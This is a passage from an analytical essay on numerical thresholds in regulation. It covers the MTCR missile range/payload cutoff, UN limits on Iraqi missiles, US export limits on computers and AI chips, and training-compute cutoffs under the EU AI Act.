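| Parts and materials | Major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets | Components and materials, most of which also have other uses |
| How governments treat an export | Strong presumption to deny | Case by case, with more latitude |

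Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, later explained both figures. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, quotes him as saying that 500 kg is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon. Speier explained 300 km as the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought anyone was likely to use such a weapon.

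The cutoff thus closely fits one hazard, a new nuclear power attacking a close neighbour, but fits others less well. A country that can build a 200 kg warhead does not need a missile that can carry 500 kg, and a rocket that launches satellites can exceed both the range and payload limits without being a weapon. The MTCR says that space launchers and ballistic missiles use virtually identical technology, so no choice of range and payload could separate the two.

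There is a presumption against exporting systems that cross the line, but most such exports are not banned outright. The MTCR guidelines allow Category I exports "only on rare occasions", and only if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about use and resale and the exporting government takes responsibility for ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use. The only outright prohibition is on exporting factories for making Category I systems, and it applies "until further notice".

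Diplomats have used the 300/500 standard well beyond export licensing. According to Spector, efforts based on it helped end the Condor II missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, two Brazilian missile programmes and a South African one. He concedes that changes of government and the end of the Cold War also helped in nearly every case, so it is hard to estimate how much the regime itself contributed.

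The line also became a design target. In 1979 South Korea agreed with the United States to keep the range of its missiles under 180 km. In 2001 Washington allowed it 300 km as part of the deal that brought it into the regime, and in 2012 the two governments raised the limit to 800 km. India and Russia long gave the range of BrahMos, the cruise missile they developed together, as 290 km. Designers can choose a missile's range, so clustering just under the line is to be expected.

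### Trading range for payload

A missile has no single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. A simplified calculation shows by how much. If one ignores air resistance, the pull of gravity during the burn and the curve of the Earth, two formulas are enough:

Speed at burnout = c × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout)

Range = speed² ÷ g

Here c is the exhaust speed and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². A hypothetical missile has 2,100 kg of propellant, 1,200 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s.

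| Payload | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,541 m/s | 242 km |
| 800 kg | 1,651 m/s | 278 km |
| 700 kg | 1,712 m/s | 299 km |
| 500 kg | 1,850 m/s | 349 km |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this missile as carrying 800 kg to 278 km. With a 500 kg warhead, it could fly 349 km. The annex covers any rocket "capable of" delivering at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, so the missile belongs in Category I regardless of the advertised figures. Under an introductory note, governments are also to take account of the ability to trade range for payload.

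The answer still depends on how the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range and payload. Range is the maximum distance the design allows, with full tanks and no wind. For drones, it is the one-way distance at the most fuel-efficient speed and height, ignoring limits set by radio links. A drone that can fly for ten hours at 250 km/h therefore has a range of 2,500 km under the annex, even if its operator loses contact beyond 200 km.

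Payload is everything the vehicle carries or delivers that does not keep it flying, and the details vary by type of vehicle. In a cruise missile, the structure that holds the explosives counts as payload only if it can be removed without damaging the airframe. For a missile that carries 460 kg of explosives on a 50 kg frame, the payload is 510 kg if the frame can be unbolted, which is above the export regime's 500 kg threshold, but only 460 kg if the frame is built into the airframe.

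### China's M-11

The M-11 is a Chinese ballistic missile with an advertised range of a little under 300 km and a payload usually put at about 800 kg, much like the invented missile above. China was not a member of the regime, but in 1992 it agreed to follow the guidelines. If the advertised figures determined the missile's category, China could sell M-11s to Pakistan and keep its promise. American officials held that the missile could carry 500 kg further than 300 km, which made it a Category I system.

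The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) cites two *New York Times* reports on the dispute between the United States and China over missile exports. In May 1993 American officials said that China was breaking its pledge, and in August Washington imposed sanctions that cut off some high-technology exports to China. In a joint statement in October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions.

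After roughly two years and a round of sanctions, the two governments agreed to define the limit by a missile's inherent capability, as Washington wanted. A seller could no longer rely on the advertised payload, because what mattered was how far the missile could fly with 500 kg aboard.

The argument about what China was shipping continued after agreement on the definition, and the regime has no inspectors who could have checked the shipments. Spector lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-11s to Pakistan among the regime's successes, which seems generous given the sanctions of 1993. He also quotes two former American officials, Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, who wrote in 2002 that Chinese firms had kept supplying missile-related technology to Pakistan and four other countries despite pledges in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000.

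### Missiles for other weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles. Such warheads can weigh far less than a crude nuclear bomb, so a missile well below the 500 kg line could deliver them. The members agreed in 1992 to widen the regime, with effect from January 1993, and Spector describes three changes:

- The stated purpose of the guidelines grew from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, meaning nuclear, chemical and biological ones.
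- The strong presumption to deny now also applied to any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government judged to be intended for delivering such weapons.
- A new entry in Category II, Item 19, required a licence for any missile with a range of 300 km or more, whatever its payload.

Under the clause on intent, which works as an alternative-evidence clause, a missile below the cutoff can still face a strong presumption of denial on the basis of "all available, persuasive information". The guidelines list factors to weigh, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and its assurances about use. For example, the presumption would apply to a rocket with a range of 100 km if its buyer was known to be filling warheads with nerve agent.

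But the Stockholm clauses allow other evidence about the chemical itself, such as residues in polar bears, whereas the missile clause depends on what a foreign government plans to do. The Arms Control Association calls this a "more difficult and subjective assessment" than denying a specific capability. The government whose companies want the sale makes this judgment. Item 19 partly makes up for that because its 300 km test does not depend on anyone's intentions, but it leads only to a case-by-case review.

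### A 1987 number and modern drones

The annex has covered drones since it was drafted in 1987, when it named cruise missiles, target drones for gunnery practice and reconnaissance drones. Since then, air forces have come to rely on large, slow drones that stay up for many hours to watch the ground and sometimes fire small weapons. A drone that can fly all day can easily fly 300 km in one direction, and the bigger ones can lift 500 kg. The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American example, was therefore subject to the same presumption against export as a ballistic missile.

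In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, made the official American case for changing this. He argued that many drones (unmanned aerial systems, or UAS) "technically meet this definition" but pose no comparable threat of nuclear delivery. He added that members were leaving the market to sellers outside the regime, such as China, which set fewer conditions on use.

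Ford's claim about the threat is plausible for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for the regime since 1993, because a slow aircraft that can hold a steady course can spread a chemical or biological agent quite well. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports warnings about that use and older fears that buyers could convert drones into cruise missiles. It also notes that two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk of conversion.

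Ford's argument about the market would justify relaxing almost any export control that some sellers ignore. He partly concedes this, since he accepts that members should keep refusing to sell dangerous missiles even if outsiders sell them. His argument therefore depends on the claim that the drones in question are not dangerous.

### A speed limit in 2020

The United States first tried to change the text. It circulated a paper in 2017 and, in March 2018, proposed treating some slower drones as Category II. By Ford's count, members discussed the proposal at five technical experts' meetings, two contact group meetings and two full plenaries. The regime decides by consensus, and some members would not agree.

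In July 2020 the United States unilaterally announced that it would treat the presumption of denial as overcome for drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h. Officials would judge each sale on its merits, as they do for Category II items. The presumption still applied to cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and the most advanced combat drones. The Biden administration kept the change.

Ford defended the change by pointing to the word "presumption". He argued that a presumption that nothing can rebut is a rule, and that other governments had been treating this one as a prohibition without any basis in the text. He compared it to the presumption of innocence.

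He is right about the word, but the comparison with the presumption of innocence supports him less than he suggests. A court overcomes that presumption with evidence about one defendant, whereas the 2020 policy set aside the presumption against export for a whole class of aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with allowing exports only on "rare occasions", even if officials still refuse some of them. In substance the United States had amended the cutoff for its own exports, as Sunstein's account of over-inclusive rules would predict.

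Van Diepen, a former State Department official, objected in 2018 that special treatment for drones would set a precedent. He warned that armies increasingly use ballistic and cruise missiles with ordinary explosives, so a later government could use the same reasoning to relax missile controls. His objection does not depend on how dangerous drones are. If every member may decide which Category I systems no longer deserve the presumption of denial, Russia could decide that some missiles no longer do.

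The new cutoff also needed definitions. The American proposal to the regime included a method for determining a drone's speed, which the annex lacked, and a definition of "cruise missile". Ford's paper specifies true airspeed with no wind in a standard atmosphere, based on the speed the aircraft must never exceed. Although his own policy relied on a fixed technical parameter, he writes in the same paper that standards based on such parameters become outdated, and that his department was therefore trying to define bad behaviour in cyberspace by its effects.

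### Treating drones like fighter jets

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a more flexible reading of the rules for Category I, while still excluding production facilities. On 15 September the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of manned fighter aircraft, case by case and under its general policy on arms sales.

The regime has never covered manned aircraft. Its guidelines explicitly exclude them, even though an F-16 can carry far more than 500 kg for far more than 300 km. A government that reviews a drone as if it were an F-16 therefore largely exempts it from the range and payload limits. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. Officials also wanted to stop losing sales. According to Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*,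 one official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier instead of ceding the market to Turkey and China.

Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, called the revision long overdue but complained that nobody had said clearly which drones the government would export and to whom. They also asked for strict nonproliferation terms with buyers and strong oversight. Under the 2020 policy, manufacturers could at least tell which drones qualified, whereas now they have to guess how officials will weigh a particular buyer.

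The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian drones and some military ones, also relaxed its controls in January 2026, letting exporters send more drones to close partners without a licence. It kept the old cutoff by excluding drones that can carry 500 kg to 300 km from that exception, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026).

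A second rule, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), took effect on 13 August. It raised the flight-time cutoff for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the cutoff for stability in gusts of wind. The law firm Steptoe says the old parameters had covered most commercially available drones. Missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km, and the stricter treatment at 500 kg remains.

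These rules do not contradict the State Department's policy, because a drone can need a licence and still have a good chance of getting one. Under them, the 1987 cutoff still determines which exports officials must review, but for American drones it is no longer a strong indication of what they will decide. The March 2024 edition of the regime's annex still lists drones at 300 km and 500 kg, and its only marked change was to an entry on a type of steel.

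### The 150 km limit on Iraq

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted in April 1991 to set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire, required Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range greater than 150 km, along with their major parts and the facilities for repairing and making them. This was far stricter than an export guideline, because it covered possession as well as trade and provided for inspections. But its wording was simpler, since it specified no payload and did not define range.

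Iraq could keep and develop shorter-range missiles, so its engineers could lawfully work right up to the range limit. UNSCOM, the first UN inspection commission, tried to stop them from getting close to it by also restricting missile design. In 1994 UNSCOM told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm. In 1997 it barred Iraq from using the engines of certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles.

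An inspector can check a diameter with a tape measure, without firing anything or relying on Iraqi data. Diameter is only a proxy for range, however, because a wide missile may be too short or heavy to fly far. The limit was useful because it gave warning while a design was still on the factory floor.

### How inspectors judged the Al Samoud 2

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002 under Hans Blix. By then Iraq had built liquid-fuelled missiles called Al Samoud 2 and had supplied some to its army. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 to a maximum range of 183 km and the solid-fuelled Al Fatah to 161 km. These figures came from Iraq's own declarations, which reportedly listed 40 test flights of the Al Samoud 2, 13 of them beyond 150 km.

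The missile also broke both secondary limits. Its diameter was 760 mm, which gives about 60% more room for propellant per metre of length than 600 mm does. Iraq had imported 380 engines of the anti-aircraft type in breach of sanctions and said they were for this missile.

Iraqi officials answered that the test missiles had flown without guidance equipment, and that the finished missile would be heavier and stay under 150 km. If the reported count is right, about two-thirds of the test flights had stayed under that limit anyway. The resolution did not specify whether to judge the missile as it would enter service, as Iraq was in effect proposing, or by its longest flight, which Iraq's critics pointed to.

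The simplified formulas from the invented missile give a rough estimate of how heavy the missing equipment would have to be for Iraq's claim to hold. Cutting the range from 183 km to 150 km means reducing the speed at burnout by about 9%. With the same exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s, that would take about 14% more mass at burnout, or 140 kg for a missile that weighs a tonne without fuel. Whether the missing equipment could weigh that much depends on the particular design, and nobody could determine it from the flight distances alone.

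Blix called the two missiles possible violations "prima facie", asked Iraq to stop the flight tests, and brought in a panel of missile experts from several countries. On 14 February he reported their findings to the Council. Using data that Iraq had supplied, the experts unanimously concluded that both declared versions of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC therefore treated the missile as prohibited.

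Iraq had good reason to supply figures that made the missile look weaker, so a finding against it based on those figures is fairly strong. The panel asked for clearer data on the Al Fatah before assessing it, even though that missile had flown 161 km. The panel therefore treated a flight past the limit as evidence, but judged missiles by their calculated capability.

On 21 February Blix wrote to Baghdad ordering it to destroy the missiles, with their warheads, launchers and components, and to begin by 1 March. Iraq began that day. Blix told the Council on 7 March that Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles, and the total had passed 70 by the time the inspectors left, shortly before the American-led invasion.

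### Comparing the two limits

| | Export regime | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 300 km with 500 kg | 150 km, no payload given |
| Meaning of range | Defined in the annex as the most the design allows | Not defined in the resolution; inspectors asked what the design could do |
| Tests besides the limit | The buyer's intentions; range alone under Item 19 | Diameter; type of engine |
| Who decides | Each exporting government | UN inspectors, with outside experts |
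| Effect of crossing it | A strong presumption against the sale | Destruction |

In both cases the decision makers eventually judged a missile by what it could do rather than what its maker said it would do. That reading is stricter and harder to evade by quoting a heavy payload or a cautious operating plan. It also requires the missile's masses and engine data, which its maker controls. The inspectors in Iraq could demand those data and had a panel to analyze them, so they reached a finding within three weeks of raising the issue in the Council, whereas Washington had to argue about the M-11 without such access.

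The limit on Iraq was also not in force long enough to become outdated. It applied to one country for twelve years, and missiles changed little in that time. The export regime's 300 km/500 kg threshold has had to cover four decades of aircraft design, under a consensus rule that let any member block a revision. The members made their one large change to its scope in 1992, just after the war with Iraq had exposed gaps in the old text.

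Engineers can calculate a missile's range much more precisely than chemists can measure a chemical's persistence. The Al Samoud 2's longest test flight was 22% over the limit, and the experts readily agreed about the missile. A single laboratory test would often misclassify a chemical that close to a half-life cutoff. But the experts on Iraq could be this certain only after someone had decided which version of the missile and what payload to use in the calculation.

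## Performance limits in export controls on computers and chips

Engineers can calculate a computer's speed from its design, just as they can calculate a missile's range, but computers have improved far faster than missiles. The United States has therefore revised its limits on exported computers many times since the 1990s, and in 2006 it abandoned the unit it had used to measure their speed. Since 2022 it has put similar limits on the chips that companies use for AI.

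### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

Export controls formerly set computer performance limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, repeatedly reviewed these limits. Its *Export Controls* (1998) explains that a higher MTOPS figure meant a computer was faster in principle, but did not show how fast it would run a given application. MTOPS was therefore an imperfect proxy for speed, and an even less direct one for the ability to design weapons.

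In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers of increasing concern. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Exporters needed a licence for computers above these limits:

| Date of change | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
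| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The Commerce Department added the August 2000 change to its regulations that October in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Three months later, it had to issue another rule. Over the six years, the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months, while the military limit doubled about every 11 months.

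GAO reports that Commerce thought a limit could work only if it was above the level of foreign availability. Foreign availability meant that buyers in the controlled countries could get enough comparable machines elsewhere to make the controls ineffective. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS followed this reasoning. According to IT World Canada, the administration expected computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to become widely available in early 2002. A machine of that size would reach the limit if each processor contributed about 5,900 MTOPS.

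This is a sensible way to avoid losing sales for no gain in security, but it meant that the limit depended on what the market offered. A computer rated at 100,000 MTOPS was as useful for designing weapons in February 2002 as it had been in December 2001. Congress had required the President's justification for each increase to assess the military uses of computers at the new level and the effect on national security, as well as availability. *Export Controls* (GAO, 2002) found that the report justifying the 190,000 limit concentrated on availability, and called for more thorough analysis. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (GAO, 2006) again found that the justification did not fully meet the law's requirements.

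### Many ordinary computers in place of one fast one

Suppose that in late 2000 a laboratory in a Tier 3 country bought ten computers rated at 20,000 MTOPS each. None needed a licence, because each was below the limit of 28,000. If the laboratory linked them with an ordinary network, their combined rating would be 200,000 MTOPS, about seven times the limit. It would lose some of that speed while the machines exchanged data, but many scientific problems split easily into parts that run separately.

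No numerical limit could have solved this problem. Officials could have restricted the laboratory's purchase by lowering the limit below 20,000, but that would also have restricted ordinary business computers that foreign companies already sold. GAO titled its December 2000 review of the controls *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*.

The replacement for MTOPS came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods and control them through their own export laws. Its members revised the formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted the new one in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), uses weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations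 per second:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in teraflops)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were common in scientific supercomputers. The limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT, so a machine built from non-vector processors could reach 2.5 teraflops before crossing it, while a vector machine could reach only 0.83.

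APP made the comparison between machines fairer, but it still did not add up separate computers that a buyer joined with an ordinary network. The limit also went out of date again. Wassenaar's members raised it after their December 2009 meeting, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and after their December 2015 meeting, by which time it had reached 12.5 WT. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said a single processor was widely expected to reach up to 2 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

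### How long a fixed limit lasts

A limit based on foreign availability lasts until ordinary products reach it. If their performance doubles every T years, the time is:

Time = T × log₂(limit ÷ performance of an ordinary product today)

| Limit compared with an ordinary product | Time if performance doubles every two years | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 14 months | 7 months |
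| 2 times | 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 times | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |

The last column shows what happens if processor speed doubles every two years and manufacturers also double the number of processors in an ordinary machine over the same period. The resulting growth is close to the actual rise in the MTOPS limits. If only processor speed had improved, doubling every two years, an eightfold increase in the limits would have been enough between 1996 and 2002.

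Ordinary computers soon reach even a high performance limit. If performance doubles every two years, a limit meant to last ten years would have to start at 32 times the performance of an ordinary machine. Nearly everything faster than an ordinary machine would initially be uncontrolled.

### The 2022 chip rule and a slower connection

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect, the connection that carries data between chips, running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large AI models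 on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both cutoffs.

The slower interconnect somewhat disadvantaged buyers who linked many chips, but evidently not enough to satisfy the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, said its revised limits were necessary to cover chips that fell below the 2022 cutoffs but "were still useful" for training.

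### Total processing performance and performance density

The revised rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect in November 2023. It dropped interconnect speed and used two measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area counts only if the manufacturer used modern, non-planar transistors.

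The A800 can perform 156 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, and its die measures 826 mm²:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

Performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The chip's TPP of 4,992 exceeds the new limit of 4,800, however slow its interconnect is. Nvidia could not have lowered the score by quoting the speed at a different precision. With 8-bit numbers, for example, the chip runs twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays the same.

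The density measure partly addresses the problem that had defeated MTOPS. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. For example, three hypothetical chips, each with a TPP of 1,700 and a die of 250 mm², would together exceed 4,800. But each has a density of 6.8, so each needs a licence under a separate limit for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A similar chip with a TPP of 1,500 would fall below that limit, and a buyer could combine four of them to exceed 4,800.

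### The room below the 2023 limits

A lower tier of controls covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 avoids both tiers only if its die is larger than 750 mm². At 2,400 or above, the die would have to be larger than 1,500 mm², nearly twice the largest single die that manufacturers can normally print. The most powerful uncontrolled single-die chip therefore has a TPP just below 2,400.

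Nvidia soon designed almost exactly that chip for China. The H20 has a reported TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its memory is faster than that of the H100, the leading American AI chip of 2023, and faster memory is useful for running a trained model. Nvidia also sold a version of its fastest gaming card in China with 11% fewer cores, which reduced the TPP from about 5,300 to about 4,700. These products strongly support the prediction that manufacturers who control the measured quantity will aim just below the cutoff.

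Officials had expected some of this, and the 2023 rule created a procedure for exporters to notify the government before selling certain chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay below the density threshold but defeat the purpose of the rule. In April 2025 the government went further and told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the chip's memory and interconnect speed, without changing the published limits. Officials later let sales resume, so even a company that met every published limit could not tell whether it could sell its product.

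### The limits in late 2026

The limits for single chips are still those of 2023, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A rule of 19 November 2026 added countries and a limit for data centres, but none of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the limits for single chips.

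| What the limit applies to | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence for China and dozens of other countries |
| One chip, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence for the same group, with exceptions that include notified sales |
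| One chip for China or Macau | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets conditions; otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Data centre serving companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | Licence for chips going there |

(Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the first two rows if their TPP is below 4,800.)

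The limit of 21,000 dates from January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials probably set the limit to include a product already on sale. As with American drones, the older cutoff still determines which exports need a licence but is a poorer guide to whether officials will grant one.

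The data centre limit is the first of these chip limits in force to count the combined performance of multiple machines. Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on computers abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The total includes "linked data centers", sites that share work and data over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. It could still use unlinked sites, though these would be less useful for training one large model.

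It also takes fewer chips to reach this limit as chips improve. If TPP per chip doubles every two years, a limit equivalent to 750 chips in 2026 will be equivalent to about 190 in 2030. Officials would then have to raise the limit or accept that it covers much smaller operations. They never faced that choice with an earlier plan to cap most countries at 790 million TPP each, because the government did not enforce the plan and formally withdrew it in the November rule.

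### Numbers that exporters can apply

The best argument for these limits is that exporters and customs officers can apply them without judging what a buyer intends. Between 1996 and 2000, the United States set separate limits for military and civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries. GAO found that exporters had to decide for themselves which limit applied, and that this was especially difficult in China, where military and civilian buyers were hard to tell apart. The August 2000 change ended the distinction.

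The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 criteria for chips as "clear, objective". A manufacturer knows its product's speed and die area, and can work out the chip's total processing performance (TPP) before spending money on production. A port officer can compare a model number with a list of controlled chips, but depends on the manufacturer's figures because nobody can read a TPP off a sealed package.

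Chip factories face a harder version of this problem because they make chips to other companies' designs. Since January 2025 they have had to presume that an advanced chip is in the upper tier unless an approved or authorised designer certifies its performance or the chip has few enough transistors. A factory can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die area by the maximum number its process can fit in a square millimetre. This usually overstates the true number, so a result below the limit is safe to rely on. Like the diameter of an Iraqi missile, the estimate is a crude proxy that someone can check without trusting the designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed the use of these ways to overcome the presumption for designers in some countries.

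A numerical limit may not stay simple after repeated revision. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a few experts could fully understand it, and other firms would break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations. This partly supports Braithwaite, who expected precise rules in fast-moving fields to become harder to follow. But another commenter asked for simpler controls, not for a broad principle that officials would interpret case by case.

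A numerical limit that needs repeated revision can still work if an agency can change it quickly and easily. The United States issued both the 2022 and 2023 rules without first publishing a proposal for comment. It also refused to give companies long notice, because a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The A800 still remained outside the limits for about a year. A treaty whose members must agree on every change would probably take longer to revise its limits.

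Drafters can instead write future increases into the rule. The January 2025 rule does this for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most leading AI chips use. A factory can already overcome the presumption for any chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without this memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Exporters can plan around those dates, but the increases are small. If transistor counts doubled every two years, the 2029 successor to a 2025 chip with 30 billion transistors would have 120 billion, three times the scheduled limit.

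## Training compute as a cutoff in AI laws and draft treaties

Export controls limit how fast a chip can work. Several AI laws and draft treaties instead set cutoffs for training compute, the total arithmetic a developer uses to create a model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers that determine its output. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The best-known cutoff, in the EU's AI Act, is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

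### How developers estimate it

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the computers that trained it. For most language models, the first method is a short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it. The second method is:

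Training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company used 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, at 40% of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the second formula gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

EU guidance accepts either method if the estimate is within 30% of the true figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The estimate for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore fall on either side of the cutoff, but an estimate within 30% is still far more precise than most measurements of a chemical's half-life.

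Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate that text unless the data is publicly accessible, but it does not count the compute used to train the model that wrote it. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate private data is over the EU cutoff. If it used a public dataset of the same quality instead, it would be under the cutoff, although the model might be just as capable.

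### Why lawmakers use it

The strongest argument for a compute cutoff is that a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross it. Developers cannot fully test a model's abilities until after training, whereas chemists can measure a substance's half-life before a company sells much of it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, argues for a compute cutoff in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it thinks that by the time people had measured a dangerous model's capabilities, they might be unable to contain it. It also favors compute because more compute has roughly meant more capability, outsiders can check the total by monitoring chips, and compute tracks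 cost, so a high cutoff does not affect small developers.

MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $10 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $100 million, so few hobbyists will cross either of these higher thresholds by accident.

The European Commission has a more administrative reason for using compute. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that listing every ability that makes a model general-purpose isn't feasible. Compute combines model size and the amount of data into one number that companies can estimate. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach for now.

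### The two EU cutoffs

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under its guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall within it if it is unusually versatile.

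The Act itself contains the second cutoff, 10^25 FLOP, for models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page in its online edition of the Act, a model can enter this class in two ways:

- It has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any model above 10^25 FLOP.
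- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII (which shares its number with the REACH annex on chemicals by coincidence).

The procedure is set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, and the guidelines fill in the details. It runs as follows.

1. The provider estimates its total compute before it starts the main training run.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It reports the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it. A provider with a lower estimate keeps checking, because later training by the same company counts towards the total.
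3. With its notice, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider.
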